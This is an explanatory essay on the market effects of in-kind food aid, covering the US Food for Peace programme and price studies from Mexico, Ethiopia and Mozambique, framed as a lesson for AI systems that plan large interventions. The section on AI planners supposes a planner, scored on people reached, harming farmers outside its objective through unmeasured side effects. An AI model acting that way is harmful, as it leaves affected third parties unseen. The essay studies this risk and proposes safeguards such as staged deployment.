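# What food aid's effects on local markets imply for AI systems that plan large interventions

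## Food aid as an example of a large planned intervention

In-kind food aid is aid given as food instead of money or vouchers. Typically a donor government buys grain, beans or vegetable oil from its own farmers and ships it to a poorer country, where an aid organisation gives it away or sells it. This has kept many people alive, but for more than sixty years economists have suspected that large deliveries of free or cheap food may push down local prices, and that farmers who earn less for their crop may plant less of it next season. They call this fall in local production or marketing the disincentive effect, and they still disagree about how often it happens and how big it is.

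An AI planner is an AI system that chooses or recommends actions affecting many people, such as how much aid each district gets. People who design AI systems worry that such a planner could pursue a worthwhile goal competently and still hurt people the goal leaves out. Human planners may have done this with food aid, on a national scale and for decades, while economists tried to measure the damage.

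### Forms and scale

The United States is by far the largest provider of food aid, according to *What good is in-kind food aid?* (Mersie, 2025). *U.S. International Food Assistance* (Casey and Morgenstern, 2021), an overview written for Congress, divides this aid into two kinds. In-kind aid consists of commodities grown in the United States and shipped abroad. Market-based assistance consists of cash, vouchers, or food that aid organisations buy in or near the recipient country. Until 2010, American food assistance was entirely in-kind.

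In-kind aid takes several forms. The simplest is emergency distribution, in which households caught in a war or a drought receive rations and owe nothing in return. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, reached 73.4 million people in emergencies through unconditional distribution in 2025, some of them with cash, according to its *Annual Performance Report for 2025*. School feeding gives children a meal in class or a ration to carry home. The agency supported 20 million children this way in 2024, again partly with cash, according to its *WFP Annual Review 2024*. Under food for work, people repair roads or other shared assets and receive food as wages. This form is now small in emergencies, where about 565,000 people took part in 2025.

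Monetization differs from other forms of food aid because the food may never reach hungry people. An aid organisation sells donated commodities in the recipient country and spends the proceeds on development projects. Auditors have criticised this practice, which the American programme Food for Progress uses. In fiscal year 2025 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) procured 460,000 tonnes of commodities for the programme, worth $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Food Assistance* (2026).

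In 2023 the United States bought 1.15 million tonnes of food from its farmers for in-kind aid to more than 45 million people, according to *Food for Peace Title II* (2026) by InterAction, an alliance of aid groups. That averages only about 25 kilograms a person, but the food can still affect local markets because it arrives by the shipload in particular ports and districts, often in a bad year.

The World Food Programme distributed 2.3 million tonnes of food worldwide in 2025, less than half of the 4.8 million it distributed in 2022. These totals overstate how much food crossed an ocean, because they include food that the agency bought close to where people needed it. In 2024, 59% of the food it sourced came from within the region of distribution.

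### The American programme from 1954 to 2026

The American programme began as farm policy at least as much as charity. By the early 1950s, the government's farm price supports had left it with large stocks of grain that it wanted to get rid of. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 480* (1954) authorised the president to sell surplus crops to friendly nations for their own currencies, at a cost of up to $700 million, and to give surplus crops away for famine relief, at a cost of up to $300 million. Both powers were to expire in June 1957. The law's declared aims included expanding trade and promoting "the economic stability of American agriculture". The law mentions feeding hungry people further down, as a way the president could use the stocks.

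The drafters clearly understood that free food can damage a market. When selling food abroad, the president had to safeguard the usual sales of American produce and avoid unduly disrupting world prices. When giving food away, he had to take reasonable precautions against displacing sales that would otherwise have happened. Even for relief in distressed areas of the United States, he first had to determine that the food would not interfere with normal marketing.

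No clause mentioned farmers in the receiving country. Their closest protection was a condition on food donated through charities and similar agencies. The secretary of agriculture had to obtain assurance that recipients would not cut their normal spending on food because of the gift. If anyone had been able to enforce it, this condition would have protected every seller, including local farmers. But another clause directed the president to develop lasting demand abroad for American crops, with emphasis on "underdeveloped and new market areas".

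In 1966 Congress amended the programme's declared policy, replacing the efficient use of surpluses with the fight against hunger and an emphasis on helping countries determined to improve their own farming, according to a note in the US Code. President Kennedy had consolidated foreign aid in 1961 in a single agency, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which went on to run Food for Peace, as the main in-kind programme came to be known. Casey and Morgenstern judge that after the Cold War the goals moved further from surplus disposal and export promotion, towards emergency response and support for local farm markets. Spending also shifted to some extent. The Emergency Food Security Program, which relies largely on cash, vouchers and local purchases, grew from about 10% of American food assistance spending in 2010 to more than half in 2024, according to the Congressional Research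 Service.

This arrangement ended in 2025, when the Trump administration closed USAID on 1 July and Food for Peace passed to the State Department. *After USAID, Food for Peace enters a new and uncertain chapter* (Mersie and Miolene, 2026) reported that officials signed an agreement on 24 December moving the program temporarily to USDA. USDA had lost about a fifth of its staff over the preceding year, but in January 2026 it signed an *Agreement in Principle* (2026) with the World Food Programme for up to $432 million of American-grown food, about 215,000 tons, for seven countries. *USDA takes over Food for Peace with $452M World Food Programme deal* (Miolene, 2026) reported that the press release had slightly different figures.

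Only Congress can make the move permanent. Section 3101 of the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026), which negotiators released on 6 December, would transfer the legal authority to the secretary of agriculture. Congress had until 11 December to pass the bill with the year-end funding package, according to Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (2026). The administration's 2027 budget request includes no money for Food for Peace.

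Since the change of agency, the old double purpose has been explicit again. In its funding notice, *United States Department of Agriculture Food for Peace, Title II Program*, USDA offers both emergency food for people abroad and a return for American taxpayers and farmers. Officials told congressional offices that awards would favour crops in surplus, such as rice, wheat and sorghum, the trade publication Agri-Pulse reported in January. Stephanie Mercier, a farm policy adviser whom Mersie and Miolene interviewed, asked, "is USDA going to regard this as a surplus disposal program?" and said that surplus disposal would be the easier job.

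### Who gains and who loses

A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that its stated objective neither includes nor measures. By that definition, a fall in farm output in a receiving country was a side effect of the 1954 law. Reducing that output was not an aim of the law, and the only figure the law required in the president's six-monthly reports to Congress was the dollar value of the foreign currency from the sales. Officials could therefore have met all the reporting requirements for years without learning anything about farmers in the receiving countries.

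Some side effects stay within a programme, such as when a family resells its ration. Others are market-wide effects, which reach people outside the programme through prices, wages or trade. If a food delivery lowers the price of maize in a market town, it affects everyone who buys or sells maize there, including people who have never received a ration.

Whether a lower food price helps or hurts a household depends on whether it is a net buyer, which buys more of that food than it sells over the year, or a net seller, which sells more than it buys. Farmers can be either. A farming family that sells two sacks of maize after the harvest because it needs cash, then buys five when its store is empty, is a net buyer. Cheaper maize may well leave that family better off, while a neighbour who sells ten sacks and buys none loses income. Saying that food aid harms "farmers" obscures this difference,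 and much of the argument over who is harmed is about how many households are of each type.

### Why the case bears on AI planners

Food aid has several features that an AI planner's work might share. It was large enough to change the conditions in which other people made their choices. Its humanitarian purpose was good, and it often succeeded. Dan Gilligan, a researcher at the International Food Policy Research Institute, told Mersie that in-kind aid has a strong record of keeping families fed through severe crises. He also described a study in northern Uganda in which fortified food reduced anaemia among older primary-school girls from around 20% to almost zero. A planner that sent no food in order to avoid all risk to markets would have given up those benefits.

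The suspected harm, by contrast, was indirect. Any damage came through food aid's effect on prices, which then affected what farmers planted. The people harmed were often outside the programme, so the usual measures of success missed them. For example, the World Food Programme's 2025 figure for unconditional distribution in emergencies was 106% of its plan, but it counts only the people reached, not a grain seller two districts away who lost customers. An AI planner scored on that figure would have no incentive to look for such losses.

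Evidence was also slow to arrive, and donors had to decide on the next shipment before they had it. A price can move within days of a delivery, but a change in planting shows up only at the next harvest, and even then an economist has to separate the effect of the aid from the effect of the drought or war that prompted it.

The comparison is weaker in some respects because aid agencies are slow. *The Votes Are Counted. El Niño's Hunger Is Not Waiting* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the White House argues for ending Food for Peace partly on the grounds that its food takes four to six months to arrive. An AI planner could change an allocation overnight, which would let it correct a mistake sooner or spread one sooner. But it would have to wait about as long as a human agency for evidence about planting, because that evidence depends on the harvest.

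Politics also influences where food aid goes. Sam Vigersky, a former aid official, complains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s Revamped Food for Peace Bypasses the Countries Closest to Famine* that two of the seven countries USDA chose in January 2026, El Salvador and Rwanda, did not meet the threshold for an emergency, while Sudan, in its third consecutive year of famine, got nothing. He adds that USDA has not publicly explained its list. When a programme like this harms farmers abroad, the people in charge may have failed to foresee the harm, or they may have foreseen it and had other priorities. The second is a real possibility under a law intended to win new markets for American crops, and better forecasting would do little about it. The owners of an AI planner may have mixed motives too, so the comparison with food aid still holds, but it would be a mistake to treat every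 failure of food aid as a failure of planning.

No body of research yet tests AI planners on the history of food aid. Any lesson for AI is therefore an inference from what economists measured about food aid, and a reader can accept the measurements without accepting the lesson.

Three proposals for AI planners address this kind of harm. Impact regularization adds a penalty to the planner's objective for changing the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if the planner had done nothing. In side-effect prediction, the planner forecasts a plan's unintended consequences before acting, so that it or its overseers can change or drop the plan. Staged deployment starts a plan on a small scale and expands it only if the results of each step justify the next.

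## How free food changes prices and planting

All three proposals require someone to know how a shipment of grain could hurt a farmer who never receives any of it. The American economist Theodore Schultz raised this possibility in *Impact and implications of foreign surplus disposal on underdeveloped economies* (Schultz and Sen, 1960), six years after Congress set up the American programme. *Does Food Aid Really Discourage Food Production?* (Mohapatra, Barrett and colleagues, 1999) summarises his argument that the extra supply can lower food prices, discourage local farmers and so slow the country's development. *The Effects of United States Agricultural Surplus Disposal Programs on Recipient Countries* (Witt and Eicher, 1964) reports that Schultz also believed official figures substantially overstated the food's value to the countries receiving it.

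Most economists accept that extra food tends to push prices down. Much of their disagreement is about whether other effects of the aid make up for it.

### From the delivery to the next planting

Suppose an aid agency gives maize to poor households near a market town. A household can eat the maize in place of maize it would have bought, eat it on top of its usual meals, or sell it. Only the maize it eats on top of its usual meals is additional consumption. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) estimates these shares for boxes of groceries that the Mexican government delivered to poor villages. Of a box worth 206 pesos, households used 116 pesos' worth to replace food they would have eaten anyway, ate 35 pesos' worth (about a sixth of the box) on top of their usual meals, and presumably resold the other 55 pesos' worth.

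The share is low because free food makes a family better off, and families spend part of any gain on other things. Almås and colleagues (2023) estimate that when the income of poor households in rural Kenya rises by 10%, their spending on food rises by 8.7% and the calories they consume by 6.7%. If such a household spends 60% of its income on food, it spends about 52 cents of each extra dollar on food, and only part of that on maize.

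The 60% is only illustrative, but measured additional consumption is also well below the full amount of the aid. *In-Kind Transfers And Household Food Consumption* (del Ninno and Dorosh, 2002) found that households in Bangladesh ate about a third of their free wheat as extra food. The share ranged from almost nothing under food for work, which gave workers large rations, to about half in a food programme for families with children in school.

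Barrett's survey *Food Aid's Intended and Unintended Consequences* (2006) describes several ways the rest of the food affects the market. Recipients buy less, those who farm may sell more of their own harvest, and some households sell the ration to pay for other necessities. Monetization puts the whole shipment on the market. In each case sellers have more maize than buyers want at the old price, so the price falls.

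Traders can limit the fall in prices. If a wholesaler who has been trucking maize into the town can earn more elsewhere, he will send it there, which shrinks the local surplus. Where roads are bad, though, he may have no other market within reach. Aid also changes traders' costs. In *Food Aid for Market Development in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Abdulai, Barrett and Hazell (2004) point out that a badly timed delivery takes up trucks and storage that merchants need, but trucks that bring aid to a remote area can carry farmers' crops out cheaply on the way back.

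Sometimes a hungry district needs lower prices. During the Bangladesh famine of 1974–75, traders who expected a shortage held back grain, and prices shot up. The harvest was much better than they had feared, but by then many poor people had died. Barrett cites work by the economist Martin Ravallion suggesting that extra supplies can end this kind of speculation.

Free food affects planting last, because a lower price cannot change a harvest farmers have already grown. Farmers decide what to plant next based on the price they expect, and research cited by Barrett found that farmers in Kenya chose crops by long-term price trends. One emergency shipment may therefore have little effect on planting, though yearly shipments could have more. But even a single bad season can leave a farmer in debt and unable to buy seed.

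Farmers can also switch crops. Colombia began buying American surplus wheat in 1955. Witt and Eicher found that over about five years, wheat prices rose by 35% and barley prices by 80%, while the general price level rose by 62%. The wheat harvest stayed at about 147,000 tonnes, and the barley harvest doubled to 119,000. Imported wheat was only part of the cause, because better barley varieties and support from the breweries also contributed. But the case shows why a fall in one crop's real price need not reduce total farm output.

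### Cash and food compared

A cash transfer gives households more to spend without adding any food, so it tends to raise local prices. A food transfer also raises demand by making households better off, but it adds to supply. Cunha and colleagues therefore predict that a food will be cheaper when the government gives it away than when the government gives cash of the same value.

Giving away a food may not make it cheaper than if the government had given nothing. In *The impact of large-scale social protection interventions on grain prices*, Hoddinott, Stifel and colleagues (2018) allow for a case in which the price rises, because resale adds only a little to supply while higher incomes add more to demand. Cunha and colleagues think this is unlikely, because receiving a sack of maize would have to make people want more than one extra sack. That might happen with a strong luxury good, but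 hardly with a staple grain.

The effects on other foods are harder to predict. Cheaper maize draws some buyers away from wheat, but families with more to spend may buy more wheat. Sellers of foods eaten with the ration tend to gain. Free vegetable oil, for example, increases demand for vegetables and meat.

The effect on prices also depends on how many sellers compete. Cunha and colleagues use a standard model in which N identical shops each pay c for a unit of food, and customers will buy a total quantity X at a price of d − X. The price settles at (d + Nc)/(N + 1), so when a transfer changes d, the price changes by 1/(N + 1) as much. With one shop, that is half of the change in d, and with six shops it is a seventh. The small villages in the Mexican study typically had one to six shops. Free food lowered the prices of the foods in the box there by about 4%, whereas Hoddinott and colleagues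 found trivially small effects in Ethiopia.

### How far the price falls

Franklin Fisher worked out how the price effect depends on supply and demand in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Food Surplus Disposal* (Fisher, 1963). Williams and Schuh (1980) restate his formula in *Food Aid and Induced Technical Change* and note that a later economist, J. S. Mann, added commercial imports. A simple version with trade and additional consumption is:

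proportional price change = −(1 − a)(A/Q) / (es + ed + em)

Here A is the quantity of aid, Q is the size of the local market, and a is the share of the aid that would add to recipients' consumption at the old price. When the price falls by 1%, local farmers cut output by es percent, consumers buy ed percent more, and traders bring in less or ship out more, by an amount equal to em percent of the market.

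The formula comes from setting supply equal to demand. Recipients eat aA tonnes as extra food, which leaves (1 − a)A tonnes for the market to absorb. The price falls until lower production, higher consumption and changes in trade together absorb them.

Suppose a market of 10,000 tonnes, supplied by a local harvest of about that size, receives 1,000 tonnes of aid, and that a is 0.3, es is 0.3 and ed is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative. The market has to absorb 700 tonnes, or 7% of its size. If no trade is possible, em is 0 and the price falls by 7% divided by 0.8, or 8.75%. If traders respond strongly, with an em of 5, the divisor is 5.8 and the price falls by only 1.2%.

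| | Isolated market (em = 0) | Connected market (em = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price | 8.75% | 1.2% |
| Fall in local output | about 262 tonnes | about 36 tonnes |
| Extra consumption because food is cheaper | about 438 tonnes | about 60 tonnes |
| Less brought in, or more shipped out | none | about 603 tonnes |

In the isolated market, output falls by only 2.6%, but farmers also earn 8.75% less on every tonne they still sell. If they sell their whole crop, their receipts fall by about 11%. Most of this loss is a gain to the people who buy the food.

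Farmers who hardly respond to prices may lose even more. Abdulai and colleagues note that poor access to credit and seed makes African farmers less responsive to prices. If es is 0.1 in the isolated market, output falls by only 117 tonnes, but the price falls by 11.7%. A study of harvests alone would show almost no disincentive effect, although farmers had lost a good deal of income. Until the next harvest, farmers cannot change output at all, so es is effectively zero and the price falls by 14%.

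The same method gives a rough comparison with cash. If cash of equal value raised demand by the same 300 tonnes, the price in the isolated market would rise by 3.75%, leaving it 12.5 percentage points higher than with food. These estimates are probably too high for some places, since del Ninno and Dorosh found that Bangladeshi households spent almost none of their extra cash income on wheat.

The formula treats all sellers as competitive, covers one food at a time and is accurate only for fairly small changes. It also leaves out any effect of aid that does not come from a change in that food's price.

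### Other ways aid can discourage farming

Barrett thinks the common complaint that free food makes people lazy is misguided, though he accepts the theory behind it, that any gift lets people rest more. Poor people respond to extra income in this way less than richer people do, so the effect should be small if the food reaches hungry families. An agency that finds people working much less has probably given food to households that did not need it.

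Food for work can take labour from farms more directly. A project that pays well during planting or weeding may draw people away from their own fields, and a family with nothing to eat today may accept the work even though its harvest will suffer. The jobs may not go to the poorest, even though designers have often hoped that low wages would attract only them. In rural Ethiopia, Barrett and Daniel Clay found that richer households took the jobs because they had more labour to spare, while poorer ones could not release anyone.

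Food aid may also change what people like to eat. After donors sent large amounts of wheat and rice to the West African Sahel in the 1970s and 1980s, many observers believed that consumers there had moved away from local millet and sorghum. Such a shift would hurt local farmers long after the aid stopped, but Barrett found little hard evidence that it had happened. He also reports that during the 2000 drought in northern Kenya, herders received maize although they preferred milk and meat. Distillers turned some of the grain into alcohol, and the price of alcohol fell significantly.

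When food aid displaces commercial imports, foreign exporters and the traders who handle their goods lose sales. Barrett cites an estimate that each kilogram of food aid displaced 0.3 kilograms of commercial imports, which recovered after three to five years. This displacement protects local farmers, because aid that replaces imported food does not have to replace food they grow. Arega and Shively (2024) cite two studies that found aid displaced imports without affecting local production.

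American rules worked against this protection. Williams and Schuh describe a condition that required countries receiving aid to keep up their usual commercial imports. Had officials enforced it strictly, imports could not have fallen to make room for the aid, and local farmers would have borne more of the adjustment. In the formula, the rule pushes em towards zero. Williams and Schuh considered compliance tenuous at best, which presumably spared some farmers.

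Governments can do further damage if they come to rely on aid. Some economists have argued that cheap imported grain let ministers neglect irrigation and farm research while keeping food prices low for city voters. This could hurt farming for longer than any one shipment would, but it is hard to show what a government would have done without the aid.

### How aid can help farmers

Many small farmers run out of cash in the growing season, just when they need to buy food, fertiliser and labour. Free food at that point leaves them more money for the farm. It can also save a family from selling an ox or a goat to buy food. Food for work in Baringo District in Kenya appears to have led participants to buy more farm inputs. Some projects also build things that farmers need. Abdulai and colleagues describe a road built through food for work in the Ethiopian lowlands that led to new water mills and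 fruit plantations within three years.

Aid that replaces commercial imports also saves foreign currency. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that the savings can make imported fertiliser and machinery cheaper, either because the country can afford more of them or because its currency strengthens. Their model adds up three effects on a farming household's output. Cheaper food reduces output, cheaper inputs increase it, and changes in the value of the household's labour can increase or reduce it. They conclude that theory alone cannot determine whether aid reduces production.

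The logic is right, but the effect on inputs may well be small. Barrett, who co-authored the model, later judged that food aid was worth too little to have much effect on exchange rates. The benefit is also weakest in isolated markets, where aid affects prices most, because the aid there replaces local grain rather than imports and so saves no foreign currency.

Reliable aid could act as insurance, helping farmers even before a bad year. A farmer who fears losing everything in a drought may plant a safe crop with a low yield. If he knew he would receive food in a bad year, he could risk a more productive crop. As insurance, food has an advantage over a fixed sum of cash because a ration still feeds the family when prices rise. *In-kind transfers as insurance*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, finds that food transfers can protect low-income Indian households against price swings.

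Insurance may lead farmers to take too few precautions, so Abdulai and colleagues suggest tying payments to events beyond a farmer's control, such as a measured drought. In practice, food aid has rarely been dependable enough for either the benefit or the risk of insurance to be large. Barrett reports that most households did not know who would qualify or how much they would get, and that American shipments did not respond predictably to shocks in the receiving countries.

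### When to expect harm

Barrett concludes that harm is most likely when aid comes at the wrong time, reaches people who are not short of food, or enters a poorly connected market. The formula helps explain why and includes another factor, the size of the delivery.

Timing matters because households' needs change over the year. In the lean months before the harvest, a poor family with no food stored and no money would buy little maize anyway, so free maize displaces few sales. At harvest time, the same ration replaces purchases just as farmers are selling. Aid often arrives late because donors order and ship food only after a drought becomes visible. Barrett partly blames a late delivery of sorghum to Ethiopia for a collapse in prices across the border in southern Somalia in 2000.

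Targeting works mainly through *a*. A family that already buys all the maize it wants will eat little more when given some, and will instead stop buying maize or resell the aid. Poor targeting is sometimes deliberate. Awokuse (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of Food Aid on Recipient Countries*, notes that some governments have used food aid to reward political supporters. Monetization involves no targeting, and when *a* is zero, the price in the isolated market falls by 12.5%.

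In the formula, doubling the volume of aid doubles its effect. Volume matters as a share of the market the aid enters, and that share can be large even for a whole country. Williams and Schuh cite 1976 figures in which American aid supplied 19% of the wheat eaten in Egypt, 21% in Jordan and 24% in Bangladesh.

Isolation is the hardest condition to avoid. Mohapatra and colleagues observe that a central reason countries receive food aid is that their markets work badly. If traders could easily bring grain into a hungry district, the district would need less help, and free food would affect its prices less. An agency that stayed out of isolated markets would abandon many of the people it exists to feed, so it has to rely on good timing, careful targeting and the right quantity.

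The effects of these conditions also multiply. If recipients eat half of the 1,000 tonnes as extra food and the market is well connected, the price falls by less than 1%. If they eat none of it as extra food and the market is isolated, the price falls more than fourteen times as far. An agency knows how many tonnes it is sending, but it has to estimate a and em, often for a district with only a short record of prices. An AI planner would need the same estimates, and more computing power would not supply the missing price data.

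## What studies of market prices found

Simply comparing prices in markets that received free food with prices in markets that did not can mislead, because donors send food to places where something has gone wrong. A failed harvest raises prices whether or not aid follows, so aid can appear to raise them. If the food arrives late, when a good new harvest is already lowering prices, aid can appear to have caused the fall. Choosing at random which places get the food, as in a Mexican experiment, avoids both mistakes.

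### The Mexican experiment

In late 2003 the Mexican government started the Programa de Apoyo Alimentario, a food programme for about 5,000 very poor villages. For the experiment, it randomly selected 208 villages in the south and randomly assigned them to three groups. Poor households got a box of food each month in half of the villages, 150 pesos a month in a quarter, and nothing in the remaining quarter. Cunha and colleagues analysed prices from the end of 2005 in 360 shops across 194 of the villages. By then, deliveries had been running for 8 to 22 months.

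Rice, beans, vegetable oil and the other tracked foods from the box cost 3.7% less in villages that got food than in villages that got nothing. Cash raised the same prices by only 0.2%, which could easily be chance. Food therefore left prices 3.9% lower than cash did.

The comparison of food with cash is more certain than the comparison of food with no aid. If food and cash had the same effect on prices, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. For food compared with no aid, the margin of error runs from a slight rise in prices to a fall of about 7.6%.

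The effect did not wear off during the experiment. Villages had joined the programme at different times, and the price gap between villages that received food and those that received cash was no smaller where deliveries had gone on longest. New shops might still have opened, or old ones closed, over a longer period.

A fall of about 4% is small for deliveries of this size. The boxes were worth 16% of what the villages had been spending on food, and they held about as much corn flour as villagers would otherwise have eaten. In the earlier example of an isolated market, aid equal to only a tenth of the market cut the price by 8.75%. Mexican shopkeepers could order less from their distributors, so the boxes partly replaced food that would have come in from outside.

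Compared with villages that got nothing, food lowered prices by 3.6% in the less developed half of the villages, which were poorer, smaller and more remote, and by 3.3% in the other half. Cunha and colleagues attribute the average effect almost entirely to the less developed half, but this is true only of the gap between food and cash, which was about 5% in those villages and less than 3% in the rest. That gap was wider in the less developed villages mainly because cash raised prices there by an estimated 1.5%. So the experiment gives little reason to think that free food has no effect on prices in better-off villages.

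### Competition and isolation

Two other characteristics of the villages did make a clear difference, and the first was competition between shops. Cunha and colleagues had no full count of the shops, so they counted a village as having weak competition if households that bought more paid less per unit. They did this because a shop with few rivals can charge small buyers more per kilo than large buyers. Food lowered prices by 4.8% where competition was weak and by only 0.5% elsewhere, relative to villages that got nothing. The measure of competition is rough, because a household that overstates how much it bought will also seem to have got a discount.

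The second was market integration. Food aid lowered village prices by 6% where they had little connection to prices in Mexico City. Where the two moved together, village prices fell by 1.9%, which could be chance. When the researchers tested competition and integration together, each still mattered.

Weak competition matters because it allows shops to charge more than their costs. Shopkeepers in 52 of the villages told the researchers that meeting a sudden rise in demand was expensive because they had to travel to a nearby town for stock. When a change in demand lasted, they adjusted their regular orders, and the cost per item stayed about the same. If many shops competed hard, prices would already be close to cost, and free food could not lower them for long. Where there are only two or three shops, they have to cut their markup to keep selling once the government gives customers much of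 what they used to buy.

In that case shopkeepers lose more than farmers do. Factories made most of the food in the boxes, and only about 10% of households ate beans they had grown themselves. The prices of other foods matter more to local farmers, and Cunha and colleagues found no sign that the boxes lowered them. Prices for 51 foods that were not in the boxes were 1% higher than in villages that got nothing, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment is the best evidence that giving away a food lowers its price, but it provides little evidence of harm to farmers.

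### Ethiopia's safety net

Ethiopia provides a more direct test of how food aid affects farmers, because the aid there is grain of the kind they sell. Its Productive Safety Net Programme supports more than seven million rural people with cash or grain, mostly in return for work on projects such as roads and soil conservation. Nearly all of the grain is imported. Hoddinott and colleagues matched the programme's payments in 233 localities with grain prices for each month of 2015.

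Officials settled each district's mix of food and cash before the year began, so although they did not distribute the grain at random, they could not send extra grain to a district because its prices had just risen. Hoddinott and colleagues also compared prices within districts rather than between them, and adjusted for the season and for features of each market, such as its size and distance from a city.

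They found that cash had no effect on grain prices. Food as a whole had no clear effect either, but some effects appeared when they separated the grains:

- An extra kilogram of maize per household lowered grain prices by 1.3%. Average deliveries were only 0.1 kilograms a month, which lowered prices by about 0.1%.
- Average deliveries of wheat lowered the price of maize by about 1%.
- In markets more than 40 kilometres from a city, average deliveries of grain lowered prices by 1.2%.

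Hoddinott and colleagues call these effects trivially small, and they were for the deliveries that took place. The maize result is less reassuring for a larger programme. If prices kept falling by 1.3% for each kilogram, ten kilograms per household might lower them by more than a tenth. The data cannot show whether they would. The estimate is also fragile, because the researchers could no longer distinguish it from chance when they looked only at January to June, when most payments arrive.

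Competition may help explain why Ethiopian prices moved less than Mexican ones. Almost three-quarters of the Ethiopian markets had 50 or more traders, far more than the handful of shops in a small Mexican village.

One weakness of the price data is that they rely on people's memories. In early 2016, surveyors asked local leaders and other well-informed people what grain had cost in each month of the previous year. The answers followed the same trends as prices that the national statistics agency had recorded at the time, mostly in larger towns. Random mistakes would make the results less precise without making the effects look smaller. But people may well remember the general trend and forget a brief local dip, which would hide some of the effect.

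Arega and Shively's *Food aid, cash transfers and producer prices in Ethiopia* used the prices that farmers received for wheat, maize and teff (a staple grain) between 2007 and 2010. It covered 37 zones, each made up of several districts, and its records distinguished regular safety-net food from emergency relief.

Arega and Shively found that the prices of all three crops tended to be lower in the month after a delivery of emergency relief, but rainfall, harvests, the season and a general downward trend in prices accounted for most of this link. After adjusting for these factors, they found only a weak link with teff prices. An extra kilogram of relief per person, about twice the average monthly delivery, was associated with a teff price about 0.9% lower the next month. They found no link between regular safety-net food and lower prices.

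Arega and Shively think the safety net did little harm because its food was predictable, well timed and well targeted. This explanation fits the earlier account of when to expect harm, but they did not test it directly. They also warn that a zone's average price could hide a sharp fall in one district.

### Shipment size

*Food Aid, Food Prices, and Producer Disincentives in Ethiopia* (2009), by Getaw Tadesse and Shively, reached a different result using data from an earlier period, 1996 to 2006. According to Arega and Shively, it found that shipments lowered prices only above a certain size. For most of those years, before the safety net began in 2005, Ethiopia relied on emergency appeals.

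Hoddinott and colleagues list this result among studies that found negligible effects on prices, while Arega and Shively list it as support for the disincentive effect. The first reading is reasonable for small shipments and the second for large ones.

Traders can run out of ways to respond to food aid, but the price formula contains no threshold because it assumes that they respond equally strongly to every extra tonne. Suppose merchants normally bring 500 tonnes of grain a month into a town. If an agency gives away 300 tonnes a month, they can bring in 300 fewer, and the price may hardly change. If it gives away 900 tonnes, they can stop deliveries altogether, and there will still be 400 tonnes too many at the old price. Unless they can ship grain out, the price has to fall.

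The threshold may also partly reflect limited data. Tadesse and Shively had prices from only three markets and had to estimate monthly deliveries from annual shipping records. With so little data, the effect of a small shipment would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. A planner should therefore not treat the threshold as a safe limit, particularly in a market that differs from those three.

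### Mozambique

Mozambique in the early 1990s is the leading example of large effects. A long civil war had crippled farming, and a regional drought then brought the country close to famine (Donovan, Myers and colleagues, 1997, *The Effects of Food Aid on Maize Prices in Mozambique*). In 1992–93, food aid supplied 60% of the cereals available to consumers.

Much of this aid was yellow maize, while Mozambican farmers mainly grew white. *Effects of Monetized Food Aid on Local Maize Prices in Mozambique* (Donovan, 1996) reports that the yellow maize was sold rather than given away, and that it was particularly important for the urban poor.

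The main evidence of harm comes from *Food aid and food markets* (Tschirley, Donovan and Weber, 1996). As Arega and Shively summarise it, the yellow maize sold for less than it would have cost to import commercially. This discouraged farmers and traders and undermined investment in growing and marketing white maize. Traders deciding whether to buy a truck or a warehouse had to consider whether the next cheap shipment would take their customers.

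Dorosh, Del Ninno and Sahn (1995), in *Poverty alleviation in Mozambique*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated how households in Maputo, the capital, changed their purchases when prices and incomes changed, and used the results to model the city's food markets. In the model, yellow maize did negligible harm to Mozambican farming because buyers did not readily switch between yellow and white maize, and because trade across the border absorbed some of the pressure on prices. Yellow maize also reached poor people without any screening, because they were the ones who chose to buy it.

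Much of the disagreement depends on how willing people were to switch from white maize to yellow. Suppose the price of yellow maize falls by 10%, there is no outside trade, and supply and demand for white maize respond to price as in the earlier example. If buyers then want 1% less white maize, its price falls by about 1.25%. If they want 5% less, it falls by about 6.25%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how two careful teams could disagree about the harm from the same shipments.

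Neither study is conclusive. Dorosh and colleagues relied on a model, and buying habits in Maputo may differ greatly from those in a remote province. Tschirley and colleagues studied real markets, but at a time when war and drought were also disrupting prices. Large effects in Mozambique are still plausible, because the aid was an enormous share of supply and people bought it in ordinary markets. Ethiopia's safety net sent smaller amounts directly to poor families, and 93% of the households that received food told surveyors they had never sold any of it.

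### Who gains from cheaper food

If food aid lowers prices, net buyers gain and net sellers lose. *Does Food Aid Harm the Poor?* (Levinsohn and McMillan, 2005) compared the two groups using two national surveys of Ethiopian households from 1999–2000. It focused on wheat because nearly all of Ethiopia's imported food aid was wheat.

At every income level, more households bought wheat than sold it. Across most of the population, about 10% sold wheat and 25% to 35% bought it. In the countryside, richer households were more likely to be net sellers. This contradicts the common belief that cheap food helps comfortable city dwellers at the expense of poor farmers.

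The poorest households also had the most to gain from lower wheat prices, relative to their budgets. Among households that bought or sold wheat, the poorest group's purchases exceeded its sales by an average of about 8% of total spending, compared with 1–2% for the richest. A 10% fall in the price of wheat would therefore save the poorest group about 0.8% of its spending on average.

One of Levinsohn and McMillan's figures exaggerates how many people gain. They describe roughly 85% of the poorest rural households as net buyers of wheat, but by their own figures only about 20% of these households bought any. Most of the 85% must have neither bought nor sold wheat, so a change in its price would have affected them only indirectly, through the prices of other grains or through wages.

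The timing of the survey may also have made buyers look more common than they were. Levinsohn and McMillan compared six months of income from wheat with one month of spending on it multiplied by six, and that month came just after the harvest, when people may eat more grain than usual. They expected the error to be small because grain is also cheaper then.

### How large was the fall?

To value the gains and losses from food aid, Levinsohn and McMillan needed to know how far it had lowered the price of wheat. They estimated this by simulating an Ethiopia without food aid, rather than measuring it directly. In 1999 farmers harvested 1.11 million tonnes of wheat and donors shipped in another 663,000. Based on other research, they assumed that a 1% rise in price would make farmers produce 0.45% more and consumers buy 0.6% less. They calculated that local farmers alone would have met demand at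 a price of $295 a tonne. The actual price was $193, so on this estimate aid had lowered the price by about 35%.

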